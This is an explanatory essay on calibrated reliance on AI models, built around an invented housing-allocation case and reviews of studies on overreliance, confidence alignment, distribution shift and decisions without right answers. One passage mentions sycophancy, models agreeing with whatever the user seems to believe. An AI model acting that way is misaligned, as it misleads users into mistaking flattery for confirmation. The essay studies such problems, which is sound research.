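# Calibrated reliance on AI models whose data, concepts and viewpoint differ from the user's

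## How a model can differ from its user, and what calibrated reliance means

Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI model when doing so improves a decision and not when it makes the decision worse. Many researchers call this appropriate reliance. It is hardest to achieve when the model and its user differ, which can happen in three ways. A data gap exists when the model has learned from, or can see, different information than the user. A concept gap exists when the two define a category or a word differently. A viewpoint gap exists when they weigh values or frame a question differently, and it can persist even when they share the same facts and concepts.

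In this invented case, an AI assistant differs from its user in data, concepts and viewpoint. A housing caseworker has more applicants than flats and asks the assistant to rank the applicants by "need". It ranks a couple with two children, who applied in the spring, above a single man who has waited three years. The caseworker expected the opposite order. On a home visit she saw a letter in which the man's landlord threatens to evict him, while the assistant has only the application forms. By "need" she means the risk of eviction, but the assistant ranks on low income, and the couple earn less. The couple may also lose their home, because their form shows that they are behind with their rent. When applicants are in equal need, the caseworker puts the longest-waiting first, while the assistant puts families first.

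Any one of these differences would have produced the same ranking. If the assistant shared the caseworker's definition and priorities but had not seen the letter, it would judge the couple to be at greater risk because of their arrears. If it had the letter but ranked on income, the letter would not affect the ranking. If it had the letter and used the caseworker's definition but had different priorities, it would find that both households faced eviction and break the tie in favour of the children. The caseworker sees only two names in an order she did not expect, so she cannot tell from the ranking alone which difference caused it.

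Each gap needs a different remedy. She can close the data gap by adding her visit notes, and the concept gap by specifying that need means the risk of eviction. The viewpoint gap requires a decision about whose priorities count, which may be up to the housing authority or the law rather than her. All three gaps are present here, so she would have to address every one before the man moved up the list. After two correct fixes the list would be unchanged, and she might conclude that both had been pointless.

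Concept gaps and viewpoint gaps can overlap, since choosing income as the measure of need is partly a value judgement. As a rough test, the difference is one of viewpoint if the two sides would still disagree once they had the same facts and had agreed on a definition.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a real version of this task. The researchers had language models compare homeless households in St. Louis in pairs, using questionnaire answers collected from 2021 to 2024, and built complete rankings from the comparisons. The rankings disagreed with the official vulnerability scores and predicted caseworkers' actual decisions worse than the scores did, although the scores were not good predictors either. In a simpler exercise with ten pairs of households, the models' choices broadly resembled those of lay people, whose judgement may well differ from that of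 a caseworker who knows the local system.

The rankings also differed between models and between runs of the same model. A surprising answer may therefore not reflect a stable difference between the model and its user, and asking again is an easy first check. The study also gives an example of a real difference in viewpoint between two human institutions. Homelessness services in the United States generally give priority to the households at greatest risk, whereas medical triage often favours the patients likely to gain most from treatment. Someone used to one of these rules could find rankings based on the other perverse, even if neither set of rankings contained a mistake.

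### Where the differences come from

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, which stops at a cutoff date. The model has no information about later events, or about anything that nobody wrote down or the developers could not collect, unless someone supplies it in the request or through a search tool or connected database. The same text shapes the model's concepts. The model learns the meaning of "need", for example, from the way many writers have used the word, and a particular housing office may use it differently. The model's default stance depends more on a later stage of training, in which people or other models compare possible answers and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Whoever sets the standard for those comparisons has some influence on whether the model puts families first when a user has not specified an order.

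Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, point out that people now describe the outcome they want and leave the operations to the system, so a short request leaves a great deal open. Their example, "Write a TODO app", names neither a programming language nor any features. They suggest that the assistant first state what it is going to build, so that the user can correct it. They call agreement on what to do "specification alignment" and distinguish it from agreement on how to do it and from helping the user check the result. In the housing case, a statement such as "lowest income first, families before single people" would have exposed the concept gap and the viewpoint gap before the model produced a ranking. It could not have mentioned the landlord's letter, because only the caseworker knew the letter existed.

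### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the model when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the model says or does. The distinction comes from research on machinery. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews studies of people working with autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controllers, and begins with cases in which people and automation worked together badly. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

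Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, terms they took from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. AI researchers more often use the terms overreliance, for following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance, for rejecting it when it is right.

Attitude and behaviour are kept apart because trust is only one of the things that determine what people do. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A caseworker may distrust a ranking but use it anyway because her manager requires it.

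Lee and See also described three properties of appropriate trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when differences in capability lead to matching differences in trust, and high specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments instead of the whole system. Specificity matters most for the gaps described here, because a gap usually makes part of a model's work unreliable and leaves the rest intact. The caseworker has good reason to trust the assistant to add up rent arrears, but little reason to trust its estimate of who is about to lose their home.

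In their account, trust can rest on a system's performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose for which its designers built it. They noted that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. This was a fairly minor complication for autopilots, because designers and pilots seldom disagree about where the aircraft should go. It matters more when a system helps decide who should get a flat, since its designers and users may well disagree about that.

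Researchers still use the same vocabulary for conversational models, but reliance has become harder to measure. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) follow the idea from Parasuraman and Riley and from Lee and See to large language models, and list what has changed. An answer can be partly correct, or the question may have no correct answer. Fluent and confident prose makes errors hard to see. Models also tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe (sycophancy), which the user can easily mistake for confirmation. And because one system handles so many kinds of task, its competence in one area can hide its weakness in another.

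These changes make it harder to apply the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), observe that this definition assumes a known right answer and an output that is either wholly right or wholly wrong. They prefer an approach from Fok and Weld, who judge reliance by what the user could reasonably have expected. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the AI has acted sensibly even if the AI turns out to be wrong, but grading by outcomes would count that as overreliance. Judging by expectations suits the housing case better because nobody will learn for months who would have been evicted, though it requires the user to know where the model is likely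 to be weak. The right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the user and the model each are.

Ratings of trust and confidence do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Someone may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the review offers less evidence about professionals. Behavioural measures are also insufficient in some domains. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information from language models, keeps Lee and See's distinction but treats appropriate reliance on health answers as difficult to define and score. The study therefore also measured how confident people were that they could tell when to rely on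 the model.

### Why a difference is not yet an error

If the assistant had produced exactly the caseworker's own ranking, she would have saved some time and learned nothing. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that collaboration would be of no interest if human and AI always decided alike. They trace useful differences to unequal information and unequal ability to process it. To study unequal information, they trained a model to predict house prices from tables of data, then gave participants its estimate and a photograph of the house. Like the caseworker's home visit, the photograph provided information the model didn't have. The joint estimates were more accurate than those of either the participants or the model alone.

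Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the idea mathematically. They imagine a pool of separate clues about some unknown quantity, with the user and the model each holding some of them. The overlap λ is the share of the model's clues that the user already has:

λ = (clues that both hold) ÷ (clues that the model holds)

If λ, the share of clues the user and the model have in common, is 0, everything the model contributes is new. As λ approaches 1, the model only repeats what the user knows. When the two are equally well informed, the paper's equations imply that the new information in the model's advice, measured as precision (the inverse of variance), is (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times what it would be without overlap. This factor is a third when they share half their clues and about a twentieth when they share 90 per cent.

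A model that draws on separate information can be very useful to its user. In one example, a disease affects 0.1 per cent of patients. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. Because the disease is so rare, a positive finding from one of them means only a 6.5 per cent chance that the patient is ill. If both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent.

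That jump depends on the evidence being separate. People often treat two sources as independent when they are not, which economists call correlation neglect. In this model, a user who does so can make worse decisions with the AI's advice than without it. The caseworker and the assistant both read the couple's income on the same form, so the assistant's agreement that the couple are poor adds no evidence.

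A more capable model does not necessarily help with any of this. Amin and colleagues show that λ stays roughly constant as a model improves, provided the model keeps drawing at random on the same pool of accessible information. A stronger assistant would read the forms better but still lack access to the letter. Connecting it to the office's case notes could change that.

Differences in error matter as well as differences in information. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when the AI's errors tend to run opposite to the person's, some strategies guarantee better decisions on average. People still need to know what information they have that the model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes child-welfare workers who hear a caller on a hotline, while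 a predictive model uses only administrative records. It cites field research in which people were often unaware of what they alone knew.

All these arguments assume a fact that both parties are trying to estimate, such as a price or a diagnosis. They fit data gaps well but concept gaps less directly. A ranking by income, for example, estimates something other than eviction risk, so it is useful only to a user who realises what it measures. The arguments mostly fail for viewpoint gaps. No measurement will show whether families should come before people who have waited longer, so averaging the two parties' orderings cannot cancel out their errors or bring them closer to a truth. The assistant's ordering might still give the caseworker a reason to reconsider her own, but she would have to judge it as an argument.

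### People and models adapt to each other

The differences between a model and its user can also change over time. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers and objected that much research treats alignment as a fixed, one-way task of making AI match human aims. They describe two simultaneous processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise a model. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adjust to it. People's values and preferences may change as they use the technology, so a model that matches them now may not match them later. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025) continue this programme with a workshop on how people and AI systems adapt to each other. Its aims include critical engagement by users.

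Adapting to a model can also mean giving way to it. Pokharel and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Kube and colleagues asked 458 online workers to play caseworkers and choose between homeless households, without telling them which households to prefer. Some participants also saw a statistical model's estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again within two years. The estimates moved undecided participants towards helping the lower-risk household and strengthened the leanings of those who already had their own style of deciding. The participants were lay people and the AI was a simple risk score with three levels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals talking with a language model.

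If the caseworker's rankings and the assistant's begin to agree after some months, she may have taught it her office's rules, or she may have started to think of need as low income. If she had written down her own rankings before looking at the assistant's, she could check whose had changed.

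## Setting the standard: how much reliance would be right

Some invented round numbers show how the right amount of reliance varies with the accuracy of user and model, and with the user's ability to tell where the model is weak. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and that 75 per cent of the cases resemble its training data. On these familiar cases it is right 90 per cent of the time. On the other 25 per cent, which are unfamiliar, it is right 50 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. The user is right 70 per cent of the time on both. A user who always follows the model then scores

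0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

That is ten points better than the user would do alone. Overriding the model (giving one's own answer instead) would help on the unfamiliar cases. A user who overrode it on all of those cases and no others would score 0.85.

Real users cannot be sure which cases are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose that the user overrides it whenever a case looks unfamiliar. The hit rate h is the share of unfamiliar cases that the user recognises, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of familiar cases that the user wrongly suspects. Recognising an unfamiliar case raises the chance of a right answer from 0.50 to 0.70. Such cases make up 0.25h of the total, so the gain is 0.25h × 0.20, or 0.05h. A false alarm lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.70 on 0.75f of the cases, which costs 0.15f. The user therefore scores

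0.80 + 0.05h − 0.15f

Looking for unfamiliar cases raises the score only if 0.05h is greater than 0.15f, so the hit rate h must be more than three times the false-alarm rate f. A user who recognises 60 per cent of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the familiar ones scores 0.815. If the false-alarm rate rises to 30 per cent, the score falls to 0.785, which is lower than if the user had never questioned the model. This assumes that the cases the user flags are no harder or easier than others of the same kind.

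The threshold is three because there are three familiar cases for every unfamiliar one, and a mistaken override costs as much as a justified one gains. It changes quickly with the user's own accuracy, u. For any u between 0.50 and 0.90, overriding pays if

h ÷ f > 3 × (0.90 − u) ÷ (u − 0.50)

Spotting cases unfamiliar to the model helps a user who is right 60 per cent of the time only if their hit rate is more than nine times their false-alarm rate, because they would fail on those cases almost as often as the model. A user who is right 80 per cent of the time only needs to spot them better than chance.

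Many interfaces encourage doubt whenever the model's confidence is low, without considering how likely the user is to be right. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) instead compared the user's and the model's chances of being right in each case. Their 293 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers inferred each participant's decision rules from a sample of answers, let the participant correct the rules, and used them to estimate how well that participant would do on similar cases. Interfaces that used both estimates led to more appropriate trust than those that used only the model's confidence, especially when the model was wrong, and improved the final decisions. The method requires similar cases with known answers.

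### Measuring reliance from a user's first answer

Experimenters have often measured reliance by counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The count is misleading when the user would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and count only the cases in which the two differ. They calculate two shares:

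Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched to it) ÷ (all cases in which the user was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user kept the first answer) ÷ (all cases in which the user was right and the advice was wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1. Raees and Papangelis set the older labels beside the newer ones for all eight possible sequences:

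| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older label | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
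| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The choice matters because, under the older label, the error in the top row is attributed to the model's influence even though the user had already made it alone. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten use the older approach, ten use the newer one, and two look at whether the technology's influence helps or harms the decision.

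Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Participants who saw only its verdict switched to correct advice in 30 per cent of the cases where they should have, and resisted incorrect advice in 72 per cent. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised the first figure to 39 per cent, an increase that was only just statistically significant, and left the second almost unchanged at 69 per cent. The participants' main error was failing to switch to correct advice, which a single accuracy score would not have shown. However, they had some reason to keep their own answers, since the advice was wrong half the time.

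In the example with familiar and unfamiliar cases, even the best possible user falls short of a perfect score on both measures. If the user's errors are unrelated to the model's within each kind of case, both are right in 56 per cent of cases and both wrong in 6 per cent. Only the model is right in 24 per cent, and only the user in 14 per cent. The final score is therefore

0.56 + 0.24 × (relative AI reliance) + 0.14 × (relative self-reliance)

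A user who always follows the model has values of 1 and 0, and scores 0.80. A user who overrides it on exactly the unfamiliar cases has values of about 0.84 and 0.63, and scores 0.85. This user still follows the model into some errors on familiar cases and rejects some of its correct answers on unfamiliar ones. Knowing only which cases are familiar is not enough to avoid these mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the user or the model, whichever was more accurate on average.

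They count reliance as appropriate when the final decisions are better than both the user's and the model's alone, which many researchers call synergy. In the example, this means scoring above 0.80, which again requires h to be more than three times f. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) study the general conditions for synergy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Their definitions imply that, if the user always keeps an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the model only when the user's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap": when the model is much more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians may stop correcting it, which removes the remaining chance of synergy.

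### Following too often and following at the wrong times

A user can follow a model the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that arises when researchers ignore this. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers look for the source of the losses, they mostly find people accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

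Guo and colleagues define reliance as a rate, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare people's performance with that of an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information. Their framework uses four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of the two scores that the person and the AI would achieve alone.
- The benchmark, R, is what the rational decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case.
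- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is what the rational decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- The observed score, B, is what the real person achieved.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the two could add. The framework uses it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

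Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

In the worked example, the baseline is 0.80. If familiarity is the only clue available, the benchmark is 0.85, so the most a user can gain is 0.05. Someone who always follows the model loses all of this gain through reliance and none through discrimination. The best user follows the model in 67 per cent of disagreements. A user who follows it equally often but chooses the cases at random has the right rate of reliance but scores only 0.767, which is worse than never overriding the model. This user's discrimination loss is about 1.7 times the possible gain. Telling them to trust the model more, or less, would not help them recognise which cases to override.

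Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments and found this problem in real data. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. The participants did follow it more often than the benchmark rate, but correcting the rate alone would have gained them very little, because most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was much better than the participants. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by consulting the participants' answers, so the experiment could hardly have found synergy with any interface.

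The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation fitted to the experiment's own answers can overestimate how well the imaginary decision-maker would perform. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows that a reliance score can improve without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by type of input. But participants rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference well within chance. The explanations had made them somewhat more willing to follow the AI whether it was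 right or wrong, which raises the score whenever most of the advice is correct.

### Why accurate confidence values can be unusable

To rely on a model only when it is right, a user needs some sign of which answers to doubt. One obvious sign is the model's own confidence, if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are correct 70 per cent of the time. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested their 2023 theoretical result that even perfectly calibrated confidence values can leave a sensible user unable to make the best decisions if the values do not also line up with the user's own confidence.

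A simplified version of their card game shows the difficulty. A player guesses whether a card drawn from a pile will be red, after seeing some of the pile and a model's estimate. The model gives a 60 per cent chance of red for two piles, one of which is really 80 per cent red and the other 40 per cent. It gives 40 per cent for two more piles, which are really 60 and 20 per cent red. Each estimate is correct on average, so the model is calibrated. Whether the player can use it depends on which cards are visible:

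| Model's estimate | Visible cards | Real share of red if the visible cards mislead | Real share of red if they point the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Mostly red | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | Mostly black | 80% | 40% |
| 40% | Mostly red | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | Mostly black | 60% | 20% |

If the visible cards mislead, red is less likely when both the player and the model favour red (40 per cent) than when both favour black (60 per cent). A player who bets on red more readily as the two confidence values rise will therefore do badly. The winning rule is to bet against the colour the visible cards suggest, which few people would guess without a lot of practice. If the visible cards point the right way, ordinary reasoning works, even though the model's estimates are the same in both cases.

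Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the required property alignment. Take h as the user's confidence that the outcome will occur, before seeing the model's estimate, and a as the model's confidence in the same outcome. (This h has nothing to do with the hit rate.) The two are perfectly aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′,

P(outcome | h, a) ≤ P(outcome | h′, a′)

The outcome must never become less likely when both confidence values rise or stay the same. The largest violation of this condition is called the maximum alignment error, and it is 0.40 in the misleading column of the table. The 2023 work showed that this error limits how close a rational user can come to the best possible decisions. It also showed that designers can adjust a model to meet the condition by calibrating it separately for each level of the user's confidence, a procedure called multicalibration.

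The researchers recruited 703 people online for the experiment. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a randomly drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. Each point won was worth 12 pence. The AI was calibrated by design, and the researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. There were four groups of about 100 people each. The first saw cards that pulled their confidence the wrong way, as in the misleading column. The second saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and the third saw an unbiased sample. The fourth saw cards biased like the first group's, but with AI estimates adjusted by multicalibration using data from the remaining 302 participants.

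The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.06 in the third. When participants' first guess had been wrong, their final guess matched the best available guess more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the first, by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poor calibration cannot explain this difference, because the AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the first group. In some games in the better-aligned groups, the AI also misled people whose first guess had been right.

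Adjusting the AI's estimates cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved the final guesses by only 0.02. The evidence for that improvement was decisive when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The 0.02 figure is a better guide than the larger one to what a designer could achieve, because only the estimates changed. The groups behind the larger figure differed in the cards they saw as well as in how well aligned their AI was. The researchers suggest that a finer adjustment might do more, but it would need more data on how confident users are before they see the model's answer.

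Alignment may matter more over time, because it reduces what a user has to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that without it a user may have to learn the right response to every combination of their own confidence and the model's. With perfect alignment, the user needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence. Someone who distinguishes four levels, working with a model that reports whole percentages, would need four cut-offs instead of about 400 rules. Without alignment, the total loss over T decisions can grow at least as fast as √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels that the user and the model have. With alignment, a simple learning method keeps the loss to the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B. The proof assumes that the user learns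 the outcome after every decision. A doctor waiting for a laboratory result may get that feedback, but a housing caseworker usually does not.

Other experiments also suggest that correct confidence values are not enough. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that calibrating a model did not by itself bring non-experts' decisions closer to its predictions. Decisions moved closer when the researchers also adjusted the displayed values for the way people typically misjudge probabilities. Participants reported much the same trust in the model whichever method the researchers used. A closer match between decisions and predictions means more reliance on the model, which is an improvement only where that reliance is warranted.

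Users' confidence in their own judgments can also be miscalibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after practising with an AI that was 94 per cent accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. When the participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the overcautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because their answers became less extreme. Accuracy in sorting the cells rose by about three points in all the groups. The overcautious probabilities were thus more useful than the corrected ones for teaching people to judge their own uncertainty, which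 they need to do before they can compare it with the model's.

### Decisions with no known right answer

Every standard so far requires someone to know, at least eventually, which answers were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have applied these standards to decisions that do not meet this requirement. They borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, and any missing probabilities could in principle be found. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknown or unknowable, and the goals may be unclear.

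Their example is a hiker who comes to a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly states, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. By the usual standard this was appropriate reliance, since the advice was correct and the hiker followed it. The standard does not cover whether the hiker should have been looking for the shortest path, or should have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

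Benk and Sokol identify several assumptions behind the usual standard that fail here. It assumes that some authority can determine which outputs are correct. It also assumes a fixed point of comparison, although using an AI may change a person's goals and therefore what counts as good advice. And it takes the framing of the decision as given, when framing is often the hardest part. They distinguish three levels at which an AI could help: choosing among options, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Relying on a recommendation is one strategy among many, so researchers who measure only whether people accept recommendations have already fixed those people's strategy, goals and options.

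They apply the objection to Guo and colleagues, whose framework assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark. They think the framework works well because, and only when, the decision problem has already been settled. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the worked example, which stipulates that every case has a right answer and that all errors are equally bad. A user who minds one kind of error more than another would need different weights, and the threshold of three would change.

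The objection is a weaker reason to give up measurement, and Benk and Sokol do not argue for that. They accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems, and many large decisions contain such problems. In the housing case from the previous section, one small-world question is whether the assistant has added up a couple's rent arrears correctly. The caseworker can check a sample of the totals and calculate how often she should rely on them.

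The question of whether a household will be evicted within six months also has an answer, but the office learns it late and only for some households. If the office gives a family a flat, nobody will find out whether the family would have lost its old home. The office can still use past cases to estimate how accurate the assistant and its caseworkers are, as long as it takes into account that the households it helped are missing from the record. For a single decision, Fok and Weld's standard still applies, which is to judge reliance by what the caseworker could reasonably have expected at the time.

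Benk and Sokol would judge questions of priority, which no later event can settle, by the decision process: how well the structure of the decision represents the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. They offer no way of measuring this, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury. People also need some evidence of how strategies tend to turn out to know which ones are suitable, so the assessment cannot ignore outcomes altogether.

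A process standard can still be specific enough for someone to fail it. The caseworker would fail if she did not know that the assistant's ranking put families first, or if nobody with the authority to set that priority had chosen it. She would also fail if she applied the priority to one family but not to another in the same position, or if her only reason for the final order was that the assistant had produced it. Agreeing with the assistant would not be enough to pass. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers on personal and moral questions, cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A caseworker who already favoured families might never notice that the assistant had put them first for a reason she would reject.

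Recording the user's first answer is useful even when there is no correct answer to compare it with. The office can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance in that case, but it can count how often its caseworkers change their order after seeing the assistant's. If they nearly always move towards the assistant's order on questions of priority, the assistant's default has in practice become the office's policy, and the people responsible for that policy can decide whether they want it.

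## Checking whether the model has the relevant data

When a model's answer looks wrong, it makes sense to check for missing data first, because the user can often test for it by adding a fact and asking again. The case may be unlike those in the training data, the model may lack a fact about this case, or something relevant may have happened after training ended. All three gaps could affect the housing assistant. Perhaps most of the applications it learned from came from families, so it handles single applicants badly. It has not seen the landlord's letter. And if the law on evictions changed last month, it may still be applying the old law.

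### Cases unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model meets in use and the cases it learned from. The model usually still gives an answer, which looks no different from its others. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) reports how far accuracy fell in two medical models. A model that classifies skin lesions was right 92 per cent of the time on images from the collection it was trained on, but 74 per cent on images from another collection. A model for lung sounds fell from 79 per cent to 2 per cent on recordings from a different source. Given photographs of faces, the skin model labelled every one a vascular lesion.

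To check for this gap, the user compares the case with the model's training data by place, period, age group, language and recording device. This is practical for a narrow model if the developer has described the training data. Few subjects are wholly absent from a large language model's training data, so the user has to estimate how much people have written about the subject in question. National tenancy law is probably well covered, for example, while one town's rules for allocating flats may appear on a single web page or none.

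Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people compensate for a model's weakness on unfamiliar cases. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. The researchers trained simple models only on defendants above a certain age (25 in one task and 26 in the other) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 online participants, divided among six versions of the interface, one of which offered no AI help. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Working alone, people and models achieved these accuracies:

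| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no version of the interface reliably beat the model. The table suggests why. In the two court tasks, the model lost its advantage on younger defendants, but people found those cases harder too. In the profession task, the model was still eight points better than people on the unfamiliar biographies, so a user who recognised every one as unfamiliar and overrode the model would have lost accuracy. An unfamiliar case is a reason to look more closely, but it justifies an override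 only if the user is likely to do better than the model, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Participants in the court tasks agreed with the model roughly ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. Agreement also fell among participants who had never seen the model's predictions, so at least some of the drop must come from the cases themselves and not from participants noticing the model's weakness. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar biographies. The researchers suggest that short texts left people less sure of their own judgement.

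Some participants could also change details of a case, such as the defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed. In the court tasks, these participants found the AI's help more useful than those with a fixed display did, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied the same problem with house prices. People relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this result surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Unfamiliar cases may lower people's confidence in their own answers even more than their confidence in the model's.

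### Warning the user about unfamiliar cases

People may also vary their corrections too little when familiar and unfamiliar cases are mixed. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which participants could correct an algorithm's numerical predictions. The ideal corrections were larger for unfamiliar cases, but participants who saw both kinds made corrections that were too similar. Their answers were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

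The researchers then added a warning when a case's values were unlike those in the training data, and an endorsement when they were typical. The warning reduced the distance between people's predictions and the best prediction by 35 per cent on average, the endorsement by 28 per cent, and the two together by 49 per cent. In a further experiment, the labels still helped when some cases lay only just outside the range of the training data. This is fairly strong evidence that a simple label can help, because the researchers measured how good people's predictions were, not only what they thought of the model.

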